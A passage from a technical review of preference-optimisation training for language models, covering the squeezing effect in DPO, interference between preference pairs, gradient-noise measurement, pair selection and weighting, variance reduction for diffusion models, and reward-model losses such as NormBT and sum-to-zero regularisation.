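The filter mostly removed pairs in which both responses were refusals or neither was. When the researchers trained on each type separately, refusals fell in both cases. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Filtering this heavily discards most of the data, and the experiment does not show whether filtering by CHES would help a general-purpose assistant, which has to learn many finer distinctions.

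### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different explanation, based on how a model turns raw scores into probabilities. When a training step pushes down one token, that token's score falls by the step size times 1 minus its probability. Every other token's score rises by the step size times its own probability, so the most likely of the other tokens rises the most.

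The table shows the effect on four tokens with a step size of 1, when the scores are free to move independently.

| Token | Before | Push down D | Push down A | Raise C and push down D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

Pushing down D frees only 0.008 of probability, yet A gains 0.10, mostly from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected token is already unlikely and the model strongly favours another token. Pushing down A, the most likely token, has a much milder effect, and all the other tokens gain probability.

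Ren and Sutherland argue that this explains why every response they tracked eventually lost probability during DPO. They trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 comparisons and tracked the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. To see where the probability went, they took each chosen response and summed the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. It is useful to log because it comes from the same calculation as the chosen log-probability. A steep rise means that the model is concentrating probability on its most likely tokens, whether or not they are good ones, which Ren and Sutherland suggest could lead to repetitive text.

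They also tested the explanation by changing the training. If the effect is worst for unlikely rejected responses, making those responses more likely before DPO should reduce it. They fine-tuned a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on both the chosen and rejected responses, then ran DPO as usual. Other responses lost probability more slowly. Before DPO, this model won about 47% of comparisons with one fine-tuned only on chosen responses. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku.

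Razin and colleagues object that squeezing alone cannot make the chosen response less likely. As the last column of the table shows, raising C lowers every other token's score by that token's probability, which exactly cancels the boost it gets from pushing down D, so C gains. Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when the text preceding them is the same, but argue that squeezing still dominates when it differs, as it usually does after the first few words of the two responses. They leave the interaction between the two pushes to later work. The rise in the top tokens' probability is good evidence that squeezing happens in real models, but it does not show how much of the fall in the chosen responses' probability squeezing causes.

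*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also finds squeezing in models that process images and text, and traces it to rejected responses that already have low probability under the model. DPO's shrinking step size is often not enough to prevent this. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a policy-gradient method, and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

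### Spillover from other pairs

Another cause appears only when a model trains on many pairs. For a small step of gradient descent on a batch, the change in the chosen log-probability of pair i is approximately the sum, over every pair j in the batch, of

C_j s_w,i · (s_w,j − s_l,j),

where C_j is the positive step factor for pair j. The term with j = i is the one from the previous section. The rest are effects of other pairs, and any of them can be negative.

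In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared one training step on a single pair with one step on the whole dataset. After the single-pair step, the chosen response gained probability and the rejected one lost it. A response that was similar in meaning to the chosen one but not in the training data also gained probability, and unrelated responses barely changed. After the step on the whole dataset, many chosen responses lost probability, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to similarities in meaning between responses in different pairs.

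Preference pairs can interfere with each other when they contradict. For example, a polite refusal may be the chosen response to a dangerous request and the rejected response to a harmless one. If the model represents the two prompts similarly, training on each pair partly reverses the effect of training on the other. Razin and colleagues prove that pairs with no responses in common can also interfere. Training a model to prefer response A to response B after one prompt may also raise the probability of A after a similar prompt, which lowers the probability of the response chosen there.

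Kim and colleagues' comparison can also be used to diagnose why a chosen response is losing probability. One can train a copy of the model for one step on that response's pair alone. If the response gains probability in this step but loses it when the model trains on the full batch, other pairs are responsible. If it loses probability even in this step, the cause lies within the pair.

### When a fall is expected

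Where the responses came from affects how one should read the curves. Suppose that both responses in each held-out pair are ordinary samples from the reference policy. The average change in log-probability over such samples is

average of log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ),

which is never positive. Averaged over chosen and rejected responses together, log-probability must therefore fall as soon as the policy changes its predictions on those prompts. The chosen responses can gain on average only if the rejected ones lose at least as much. No such rule applies to responses that people or other models wrote.

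Even perfect training would lower the probability of some chosen responses. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective changes a response's log-probability by r(x, y)/β − log Z(x), so a response becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x). For three equally likely responses with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and β = 0.1, the best policy raises the top response's probability from 0.333 to 0.993 and cuts the middle one's to 0.007, even though the middle response would usually be chosen over the worst one.

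This may be why DPO often improves models even as chosen responses become less likely. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following. But sampling responses from the model does not always prevent harm, because training on pairs of its own responses made Llama-3-8B-Instruct comply with unsafe requests.

### Telling harmless falls from harmful ones

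The best evidence is the text the model generates after training. Tasks with checkable answers can be evaluated by accuracy on fresh samples, and safety training by how often the model refuses unsafe requests. For open-ended tasks, a judge can compare samples from before and after training, along with a check for repetition or a change of meaning that an average score could hide. If the chosen log-probability has fallen but the samples are as good or better, there is little reason to intervene. Tracking the log-probability of paraphrases of the chosen responses can help show where the lost probability went, but in Ren and Sutherland's runs it fell even faster than that of the originals, so a fall in both is not enough to show harm.

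Sampling from the model is worthwhile even when both curves look ideal. Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12 and built training pairs from five correct and five incorrect responses, leaving out the model's most likely response, which was wrong. During DPO, the correct responses gained probability and the incorrect ones in the pairs lost it, as intended, but the omitted wrong response also gained probability. This could not have appeared in a log of chosen and rejected responses, because the omitted response was in neither group.

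They also present a theorem that when the chosen response loses probability, most of the lost probability goes to the model's most likely output. This fits the squeezing effect but cannot hold in general, because in the Llama-3-8B runs that preferred "Yes" to "No", "Yes" was already the most likely token, at 0.99, and lost nearly all of its probability to other spellings. It is sensible to check the most likely output first, but only sampling can show whether the lost probability went there.

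## Measuring gradient noise and choosing pairs that reduce it

Gradient noise is a separate problem from the drops in probability described so far. With a pairwise loss, the gradient of a small batch varies around the exact gradient for up to four reasons.

- The label is partly random. Two judges may choose differently between the same two responses, and so may one judge on different days.
- The batch contains only a few of the pairs that the model could have produced for each prompt.
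- It contains only a few of the possible prompts.
- The log-probabilities may be estimates. An ordinary language model computes them exactly, apart from rounding, but a diffusion language model cannot.

For the first three, the variance splits into separate terms. Take two responses y_1 and y_2, and let p be the probability that a judge prefers y_1. Let q be the model's prediction of p, and let g = β(s_1 − s_2), the gradient of the difference between their implicit rewards. A DPO step moves the parameters along (a − q)g, where a is 1 if the judge picks y_1 and 0 otherwise. Added up over all parameters, the variance for one random comparison is

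average of p(1 − p)‖g‖² + variance of (p − q)g among pairs for the same prompt + variance of the prompts' averages.

The three terms come from the label, the pair and the prompt. A batch of B independent comparisons divides them all by B.

*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) splits the variance another way, into variation in the size of DPO's weighting factor and variation in the direction of the gradient, and uses the split to order training pairs by difficulty. At the start of training, the weighting factor is the same for every pair, so all the variance comes from the log-probability gradients.

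### How much one label reveals

Suppose judges prefer y_1 60% of the time and the model predicts 50%. The push on the margin, a − q, is +0.5 for 60% of labels and −0.5, the wrong direction, for the other 40%. The average push is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each push is five times as large as the average. The average of n labels has a standard error of 0.49/√n, so it takes about 24 labels to reduce the noise to the size of the signal.

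| True win rate | Average push | Standard deviation | Comparisons until the average equals its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 99 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 |

The label's variance, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on the model's prediction. When the model correctly predicts a preference probability of 0.6, the gradient with respect to the reward difference averages zero, but its standard deviation is still 0.49, so the parameters keep fluctuating unless the step size shrinks. If each pair has only one label, a second pass through the data doesn't help because it reuses the same labels. The errors then cancel only across different pairs that affect the same parameters.

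Random labeling mistakes weaken the signal as well as adding noise. If 10% of the labels in the example flip at random, the observed win rate drops from 0.6 to 0.58, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 24 to 38. Systematic mistakes are worse because more data won't average them out. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares the two on Pythia-2.8B, trained with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. With random flips, accuracy at ranking pairs fell from 63.3% to 57.0% as the share of flipped labels rose. When the flips depended on response length, accuracy dropped to 51.7% at the first increase and stayed near chance.

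### Measuring noise in a run

The gradient norm in most training logs is a poor measure of noise. It is the length of the batch's average gradient, so a small value may mean that every pair has a small gradient or that large gradients cancel. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) warns about this cancellation. The norm also depends on β. At the start of training, doubling β doubles both the average gradient and the scatter of individual gradients around it, so their ratio stays the same.

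Computing the gradient norm for each pair separately, at a frozen checkpoint, shows whether a few pairs dominate the batch. Long responses are a likely cause, since their log-probability gradients are sums over more tokens. Norms don't measure direction, so one can also compute the gradients of two independent batches and take their cosine similarity. A value near 1 means the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, and a value near 0 means each step is mostly noise.

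The gradient noise scale, which expresses this as a number of comparisons, is the total variance of a single comparison's gradient divided by the squared length of the true gradient. In the label example it is 0.24/0.1² = 24, the same number as before. For noise scale N and batch size B, the cosine similarity between two batches' gradients is roughly B/(B + N), so a similarity of 0.1 between batches of 64 implies a noise scale of about 576.

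Squared gradient norms at two batch sizes are enough to estimate the noise scale, V/‖G‖², where G is the true gradient and V is the gradient variance for one comparison. The average squared norm of a batch gradient is ‖G‖² + V/B, where B is the batch size, so measuring it at two values of B gives two equations in two unknowns. For example, if the average is 100 for single comparisons and 2.5 for batches of 64, then V is about 99, ‖G‖² is about 0.95, and the noise scale is about 104. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) uses these two batch sizes and averages the estimates of V and ‖G‖² over 4,096 batches of unseen data before dividing, because a single batch's estimate of ‖G‖² can be close to zero or negative.

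In theory, extra comparisons add little once the batch is much larger than the noise scale. When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, the best step size for plain gradient descent grows roughly in proportion to batch size. However, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites direct tests on language models in which the noise scale underestimated the largest efficient batch by orders of magnitude and sometimes followed a different trend. The noise scale is therefore safer for comparing datasets or losses at the same checkpoint than for setting the batch size. Measuring it on a small model may be enough, because *OpenGNS* (2026) finds that it depends mainly on the loss reached and hardly on model size. These results come from general model training, and a preference loss may behave differently.

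Repeating training with different random seeds takes the most compute of these checks, but it shows how the noise affects the final model. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports four DPO runs of Qwen3-8B, identical except for the seed, that reached margins of 785, 2,219, 152 and 348 after 1,000 steps. It attributes the spread to the order of the data. Using only four pairs per batch probably widened it. With IPO, whose loss has a target margin (5 here), the four runs ended between 4.9 and 7.1.

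A model's behaviour can be stable even when its margin is erratic. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated several training sequences with three seeds and measured the models' agreement with political positions. Adding DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed. Seeds are therefore worth comparing on the behaviour that matters as well as on the margin.

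### Preference variance, which is useful

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the preference variance of a prompt, PVar, as the variance of the predicted preference p_θ(y_i beats y_j) over pairs of responses drawn from the policy. Despite the similar name, this is not gradient variance. PVar is near zero if all the responses are about equally good, as with the prompt "Are you an AI assistant?", and can't exceed 0.25. Because the logistic function compresses large reward gaps, PVar also differs from reward variance, which matters in policy-gradient training.

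High preference variance is desirable because it comes from pairs with clear winners. The average predicted preference is always 0.5, since each pair counts in both orders, and for any p

p(1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)².

If the predictions match the judges' win rates, the average label variance for a prompt is therefore 0.25 − PVar. A prompt with high preference variance has less label noise and gives a larger average gradient to a model that starts by predicting 0.5.

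Guo and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the length of the average DPO gradient for a prompt:

‖gradient for prompt x‖ ≤ 8β · L · γ · PVar(x)^(1/3).

L is the length of the longest response, and γ limits how much the model's raw scores change with its parameters. The proof splits the pairs by whether their predicted preference is within a distance c of 0.5. The pairs within that distance contribute at most an amount proportional to c. Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of the other pairs to PVar/c², and choosing the c that gives the tightest bound produces the cube root.

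The bound is an upper limit, so high preference variance allows a large gradient but does not guarantee one. Cutting the preference variance by a factor of 1,000 also lowers the bound only tenfold. More seriously, the proof treats y_w and y_l as independent draws from the policy, ignoring the judge's choice between them. At the start of DPO, all implicit rewards are zero, so every predicted preference is 0.5, the preference variance is zero, and the bound implies a zero gradient. The actual gradient is −β/2 times the average of s_w − s_l, which is generally not zero, and this is why DPO can start learning.

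In practice, Guo and colleagues estimate preference variance (PVar) before training, using a separate reward model to score five responses per prompt. A second theorem accounts for this by adding an error term to PVar. The term includes twice the largest disagreement between the implicit reward and the reward model's score, so a disagreement of 0.5 adds 1, which is four times the maximum value of PVar. Support for selecting prompts this way therefore has to come from the experiments.

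In those experiments, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, a random half, or the lowest half. The top half matched or beat the random half on every benchmark, by 0.2 to 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for a judge's liking for long answers. They also trained Llama on the top 10% of prompts in UltraFeedback, using the dataset's own labels:

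| Training data | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.3% |
| Top 10% of prompts | 37.0% | 34.3% | 30.3% |
| All prompts, best checkpoint | 36.5% | 32.5% | 29.1% |

The scores have standard errors of one to two points, so they are good evidence that a tenth of the data can do about as well as all of it, but weak evidence that it does better. The comparison also doesn't include a random 10% of the data, which might have done nearly as well as the selected 10%. Guo and colleagues did not measure gradient norms or their scatter. They show that the loss fell faster and further on the top half, but that would happen anyway if those pairs were easier to tell apart.

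### Diffusion language models, where the log-probability is noisy too

A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in a row of blanks over several steps, in no fixed order. Many sequences of steps lead to the same response, so calculating its exact probability takes too much compute. DPO needs the log-probabilities of both responses in each pair under both the policy and the reference policy, four in total.

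In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace each log-probability with a lower bound that they estimate by sampling. They choose a masking level at random, hide that share of the response's tokens, add up the model's log-probabilities for the hidden tokens, and scale the sum up to the full length of the response. The average of this scaled sum over all masking levels and choices of hidden tokens is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is very close to the true log-probability for a well-trained model. A handful of samples gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the ELBO.

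The estimate ŝ of the implicit reward gap s combines four noisy estimates. Although ŝ is unbiased, the loss computed from it is biased because −log σ is nonlinear. For example, if s = 0 and ŝ is +2 or −2 with equal probability, the average loss is 1.13 instead of 0.69. Noise also biases the factor σ(−s), which sets the size of the step. If s = 2 and ŝ is 0 or 4 with equal probability, the factor averages 0.26 instead of 0.12, so the updates are too large for a pair the model has already learned. A larger batch of pairs doesn't remove this bias.

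Zhu and colleagues prove that both problems shrink as the variance of ŝ falls. The bias in the loss is at most the average standard deviation of ŝ. The variance that sampling adds, before dividing by the batch size, is at most four times the average variance of ŝ. The corresponding bounds for the gradient also include the variance of the gradient of ŝ. Their method, Variance-Reduced Preference Optimization (VRPO), combines three ways of reducing the noise.

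1. Use more samples for each estimate, eight by default. The variance falls in proportion to 1/n.
2. Give every sample its own masking level. With n_t levels and n_y maskings at each, the variance is V_t/n_t + V_y/(n_t·n_y), where V_t comes from the choice of level and V_y from the choice of hidden tokens. For a fixed total n_t·n_y, the second term is constant and the first is smallest with one masking per level.
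3. Hide the same tokens when evaluating a response under the policy and under the reference policy. The two models are similar, so their errors are too, and subtraction cancels much of them. Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling, though statisticians would usually call it common random numbers.

They then measured the variances, repeating each calculation eight times on 128 pairs. In the table, GSM8K is a school mathematics test and HumanEval is a programming test.

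| Masking levels × maskings per level | Same tokens hidden for both models | Variance of ŝ | Gradient variance from sampling | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
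| 4 × 1 | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

More samples and better-placed samples both reduced the gradient noise, and the mathematics score rose steadily as the noise fell. This is unusually direct evidence, although the gradient figures cover only one layer of the network's first block.

In the last row, hiding different tokens for the two models raised the variance of ŝ about a thousandfold but the gradient variance only fourfold, probably because the gradient depends on ŝ through σ(−ŝ), which always lies between 0 and 1. With a standard deviation of 47 in ŝ, this factor is already close to 0 or 1 almost at random, so more variance in ŝ would add little to the gradient variance. That run also had the best Arena-Hard score of the six. Lower gradient variance therefore helped on some tasks but made no consistent difference on others, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

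The finished model, LLaDA 1.5, is the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA Instruct trained further on 350,000 pairs with eight samples per estimate. Its scores rose from 78.6 to 83.3 on GSM8K, from 49.4 to 52.4 on HumanEval, from 62.2 to 66.2 on the instruction-following test IFEval, and from 10.0 to 14.3 on Arena-Hard. The score on a harder mathematics test barely changed (42.2 to 42.6), and the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell from 37.0 to 35.7. Preference training would have produced some of these gains without any variance reduction beyond the shared tokens, since training with a single sample already raised GSM8K to 80.1 and Arena-Hard to 13.5. The extra samples therefore account for 3.2 of the 4.7 points gained on GSM8K but only 0.8 of the 4.3 on Arena-Hard. They also multiply the compute for this stage by about eight, though it remains below 0.5% of the compute used for pretraining.

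*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) derives similar bounds for a KTO-style loss, which doesn't use pairs. Ordinary language models compute their log-probabilities exactly, so none of this is useful for them. The remaining ways to reduce their gradient noise are larger batches, more reliable labels and better-chosen pairs.

### Which pairs are informative

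The best pairs to choose change during training, from pairs with a clear winner early on, which help get the order right, to close pairs at the end, which help get the sizes of the rewards right. In the table of win rates, one comparison at a win rate of 0.9 gives as clear a direction as dozens at 0.6. But close pairs are more informative about *how much* better one response is, because when one response nearly always wins, the labels look almost the same for a large gap as for a very large one. The standard error of a reward gap estimated from n labels is 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), where p is the win rate, so getting it down to 0.5 takes about 17 comparisons at a win rate of 0.6 and 44 at 0.9.

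*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) takes the second view. It shows that a comparison is most informative when the two responses have similar rewards but very different gradients. Near-duplicate responses have similar rewards but also similar gradients, so comparing them is less informative.

PILAF samples response pairs to correct a mismatch between DPO's gradient and that of the KL-penalised objective DPO stands in for. Let Δ be the implicit reward gap and Δ* the true one. On average, DPO's gradient weights a pair by σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ), which is roughly σ′(Δ)(Δ* − Δ) when the two gaps are close. The KL-penalised objective's gradient weights it by Δ* − Δ, without the factor σ′(Δ). That factor is 0.25 at Δ = 0 and 0.045 at Δ = 3, so DPO underweights pairs with a large implicit reward gap. PILAF compensates by generating more of them. Half the time, it draws both responses from the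 current policy. The other half, it draws one from a version of the policy tilted towards high implicit reward and one from a version tilted towards low. In the exact form of the method, this makes a pair with gap Δ more common in proportion to 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ), which equals 1/σ′(Δ) and so cancels the factor σ′(Δ).

The practical version approximates the tilted policies by mixing the raw scores of the policy and the reference policy at each token, and needs about 1.5 times as much computation to generate a pair. Feng and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model in place of human judges. When they collected new comparisons in rounds, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training. It ended with an average reward of −9.80 and a KL divergence of 25.0, against −10.16 and 35.2 for ordinary sampling. When they collected comparisons at every step, the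 rewards were nearly equal (−4.88 and −4.96), but PILAF's KL divergence was again lower (15.4 against 21.5).

The theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the true rewards. The experiments were designed to satisfy the first assumption, but human judges would not satisfy it. The theorems also concern the variance of the final parameters after training on a very large dataset, not the variance of gradients between batches. Feng and colleagues describe PILAF as reducing variance and stabilising training, but they measured only reward and KL divergence.

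Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, consider a cheaper arrangement, in which one generates many responses per prompt in advance and pays for labels on only a few pairs. Their criterion is to choose the pairs that minimise

tr(I · Σ⁻¹).

Σ is the average of g·gᵀ over the chosen pairs and describes how well they measure each direction in parameter space. I is the policy's Fisher information, which describes how much the policy changes when the parameters move in each direction. Suppose there are only two directions, with importance 4 and 1, and each pair measures one of them. Splitting the labels equally gives a score of 4/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 10. Using two thirds of the labels on the more important direction gives 4/0.667 + 1/0.333 = 9, the minimum.

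Han and colleagues prove that the shortfall of the DPO-trained policy is at most a constant times this score divided by the number of labels. Averaged over the possible true rewards, no method's shortfall can be lower than a smaller constant times the same quantity. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry labels, a policy class that contains the best policy, and pairs that cover every direction. The ideal choice of pairs also depends on the unknown best policy, so they substitute the reference policy, which works if the two policies are similar. Because they assume bounded rewards, they can absorb the label variance p(1 − p) into the constants, so their criterion doesn't favour close pairs as PILAF's analysis does.

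In simulations with known rewards, the method reduced the shortfall by 4–44% compared with one earlier selection method and by 58–61% compared with another. It also helped a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, which GPT-4.1 judged to be better when trained on a selected 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs than on the same number of arbitrary pairs. Here too, the outcomes measured were policy quality and win rate, so any reduction in gradient noise is an inference.

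### Weighting pairs by the gap in their scores

Chang, Sun and colleagues, in *GapPO*, keep all the pairs and weight each by the absolute difference between its two quality scores. A pair scored 4.8 and 1.2 gets a weight of 3.6, and one scored 3.2 and 2.9 gets 0.3. The method assumes that a small gap means an unreliable label. *Rethinking Efficiency in Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives this some theoretical support by proving, for route-planning problems, that a larger quality gap makes a wrong label exponentially less likely and improves the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio.

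However, uneven weights make averaging over pairs less effective at reducing variance. If all labels were equally reliable, the two pairs above would reduce variance only as much as 1.17 equally weighted pairs, because the first supplies nearly all the gradient. Weighting lowers the noise only if the small-gap labels are unreliable enough to outweigh this effect. Chang and colleagues report that GapPO ranked responses more accurately than SimPO, CPO, IPO and AlphaPO on three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. This is consistent with lower noise, but the weighting also changes which pairs influence training most, which could raise accuracy by itself.

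Other results suggest that pairs with the largest reward gaps aren't the best for training. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) used the highest-scoring response in a large sample as the chosen response. The length-controlled win rate was 43.1% when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring one, and 48.1% when its score was two standard deviations below the mean. Guo and colleagues also found that selecting prompts by preference variance beat selecting them by their largest reward gap in all six combinations of dataset and reward model. The differences were mostly within two points, but their consistency is some evidence that preference variance is the better criterion. *Omni-DPO* (2025) weights pairs by both their quality and the model's current performance on them, so a pair's weight can change during training.

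Selection may often work for reasons unrelated to noise, or may not work at all. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) compared several ways of choosing a third of the data for SimPO over three seeds, and choosing prompts whose responses had high average scores worked best. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active with random selection for DPO on newly generated pairs and found random selection hard to beat. Filtering by CHES score, described earlier, targets displacement and may leave the noise unchanged.

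Better benchmark scores are weak evidence of lower gradient variance because the scores are noisy themselves. *SGDPO* (2025) reports that when GPT judged the same responses twice, AlpacaEval 2 results varied notably, though MT-Bench results were fairly consistent. A direct test, which takes less compute than a full training run, is to freeze the policy and compare the noise scale on the selected or weighted pairs with that on a random set. One also needs to compare the average gradient of the selected pairs with that of a large random sample, since a narrow selection can produce batches whose gradients agree closely with each other but point in a different direction from the random sample's.

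## Training the reward model with the pairwise loss

A reward model learns more from some pairs than from others, even when all pairs have equal weight in the loss. The gradient on a pair grows with the model's prediction error, which is desirable. But it also grows with the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses, and that distance may have little to do with how much the model still has to learn.

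### Prediction error and distance

The reward model's last layer, the score layer, computes the reward from an internal vector h as r = v·h + b. Write Δ for the reward gap r_w − r_l. The constant b cancels, so Δ = v·(h_w − h_l), and the gradient of the loss −log σ(Δ) with respect to v is

−σ(−Δ) · (h_w − h_l).

The factor σ(−Δ) is the prediction error, the probability the model assigns to the opposite of the judge's choice. The norm of the gradient is this error times the distance ‖h_w − h_l‖.

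Suppose two pairs both have an error of 0.6, but the distance between h_w and h_l is 0.5 for one and 5 for the other. Their score-layer gradients have lengths 0.3 and 3. The reward gaps change even more unevenly, because a step moves v along h_w − h_l and the gap changes by the dot product of that movement with h_w − h_l. With a step size of 0.1, the close pair's gap grows by 0.015 and the distant pair's by 1.5.

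Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, call this representation distance bias. For the layers below the score layer, they prove only an upper bound on the gradient's length that is proportional to the distance, and the proof assumes that responses with similar representations also have similar gradients. Their measurements support using the distance to approximate the length of the full gradient of the reward gap. The correlation between the two was 0.93 on Gemma-2B. On Llama-3.2-3B, it was 0.68 before training and 0.93 after some training.

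The bias matters most when a small difference decides which response is right. Xie and colleagues measured the distances between paired responses on RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The reasoning pairs were closest together and had the smallest gradients. In one of these pairs, two programs for finding a number's largest prime factor differ by a single letter, which makes one program wrong.

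### Evening out the gradients

Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / ‖h_w − h_l‖,

where μ is a running mean of the distances (by default, nine tenths of the old value plus a tenth of the current batch's mean). Training treats this weight as a constant when differentiating. If μ is 2, the weights in the example are 4 and 0.4, and both gradients have length 1.2. The reward gaps still grow unequally, by 0.06 and 0.6, but the ratio between them falls from 100 to 10.

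Because the weight does not depend on which response the judge chose, a model flexible enough to match every preference probability would end with the same reward gaps with or without it. NormBT changes how quickly the model learns each pair, and which pairs it fits more closely when it cannot fit them all.

Xie and colleagues trained two base models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. On Unified-Feedback, which includes ratings, they also tested three other changes to the loss. One subtracts the difference in ratings, m, from the reward gap, Δ, giving −log σ(Δ − m). Another multiplies the loss by m. The third, label smoothing, treats each label as 90% certain. Each cell in the table below gives the accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning category, then the average over all four categories.

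| Loss | Gemma-2B, Unified-Feedback | Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | Gemma-2B, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 75.4 / 72.3 | 71.7 / 74.7 | 77.5 / 78.6 | 67.1 / 80.3 |
| Margin subtracted | 73.0 / 71.2 | 70.0 / 74.2 | – | – |
| Margin as a multiplier | 78.1 / 72.5 | 72.8 / 74.8 | – | – |
| Label smoothing | 72.3 / 70.0 | 72.5 / 74.4 | – | – |
| NormBT | 80.7 / 73.6 | 76.9 / 77.0 | 80.7 / 80.1 | 74.6 / 81.5 |

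(The paper prints an average of 75.24 for the Bradley-Terry loss on Llama and Unified-Feedback, but the four category scores average 74.70.)

NormBT raised Reasoning accuracy by 3 to 8 points, while the other categories changed less and some fell slightly. In a repeat with five seeds and 40,000 pairs, Reasoning rose by 5.2 ± 2.1 points and the average by 1.5 ± 0.6, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. NormBT's reward models were also better at picking the best of up to 402 sampled responses, as scored by a larger reward model. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy with these models.

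Without the running mean, Reasoning accuracy on Gemma fell to 65.0, well below its accuracy with the ordinary loss. These runs used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, so dividing by the raw distance also changed the overall step size, which may explain the drop. AdamW would largely correct for a change in overall scale but preserve each pair's share of the batch gradient.

NormBT could also amplify label noise. Two responses may be close together because they differ in one decisive detail, or because they are near-duplicates and the judge's choice was arbitrary. Xie and colleagues removed pairs with identical ratings and warn that noisier data may need more care. If labels are equally reliable at all distances, evening out the gradients should reduce variance, because a few distant pairs no longer dominate the batch. But Xie and colleagues measured only gradient norms, not how much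 the gradients vary between batches.

### Why rewards can grow without limit

If a reward model already ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its rewards doubles the gap between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, which lowers the loss. Doubling them again lowers it further, so the loss approaches zero without reaching a minimum. For a single pair, the loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. The gradient shrinks at almost the same rate, so the gaps grow more and more slowly but don't stop growing.

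If several judges labeled each pair and disagreed, the loss would be lowest at a finite reward gap. For example, if 60% of them preferred one response, the best gap would be log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But most datasets have only one label per pair, and a large model can often fit all of these labels. It then predicts a preference probability close to 1, even for pairs where judges would only narrowly favor one response.

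In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) traced the growth to the internal representations. The length of v stayed close to 1 across four models, while the distance ‖h_w − h_l‖ increased throughout training in the two models where they tracked it. They argue that the resulting spread in representation lengths is the main reason reward models generalise poorly to new text.

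Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty that keeps rewards near zero. They write the penalty as the square of the batch's average reward, which would constrain only the average, so rewards of 100 and −100 would incur no penalty. However, the gradient they give is proportional to each response's own reward, which corresponds to penalising the average *squared* reward. Only this second version limits the gap between rewards. For a single pair with a penalty weight of 0.01, the loss is lowest at rewards of about 1.95 and −1.95, a gap of 3.9. Anyone using BSR may want to check which version their code implements.

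Other losses limit the gap directly:

- Label smoothing at 90% certainty has its minimum at a gap of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2.
- A hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), stops pushing once the gap reaches m.
- A normalised loss divides the gap by √(r_w² + r_l²), so multiplying both rewards by the same number has no effect.

Subtracting a margin inside the logistic function does not limit the gap. It only makes the model aim for a larger one.

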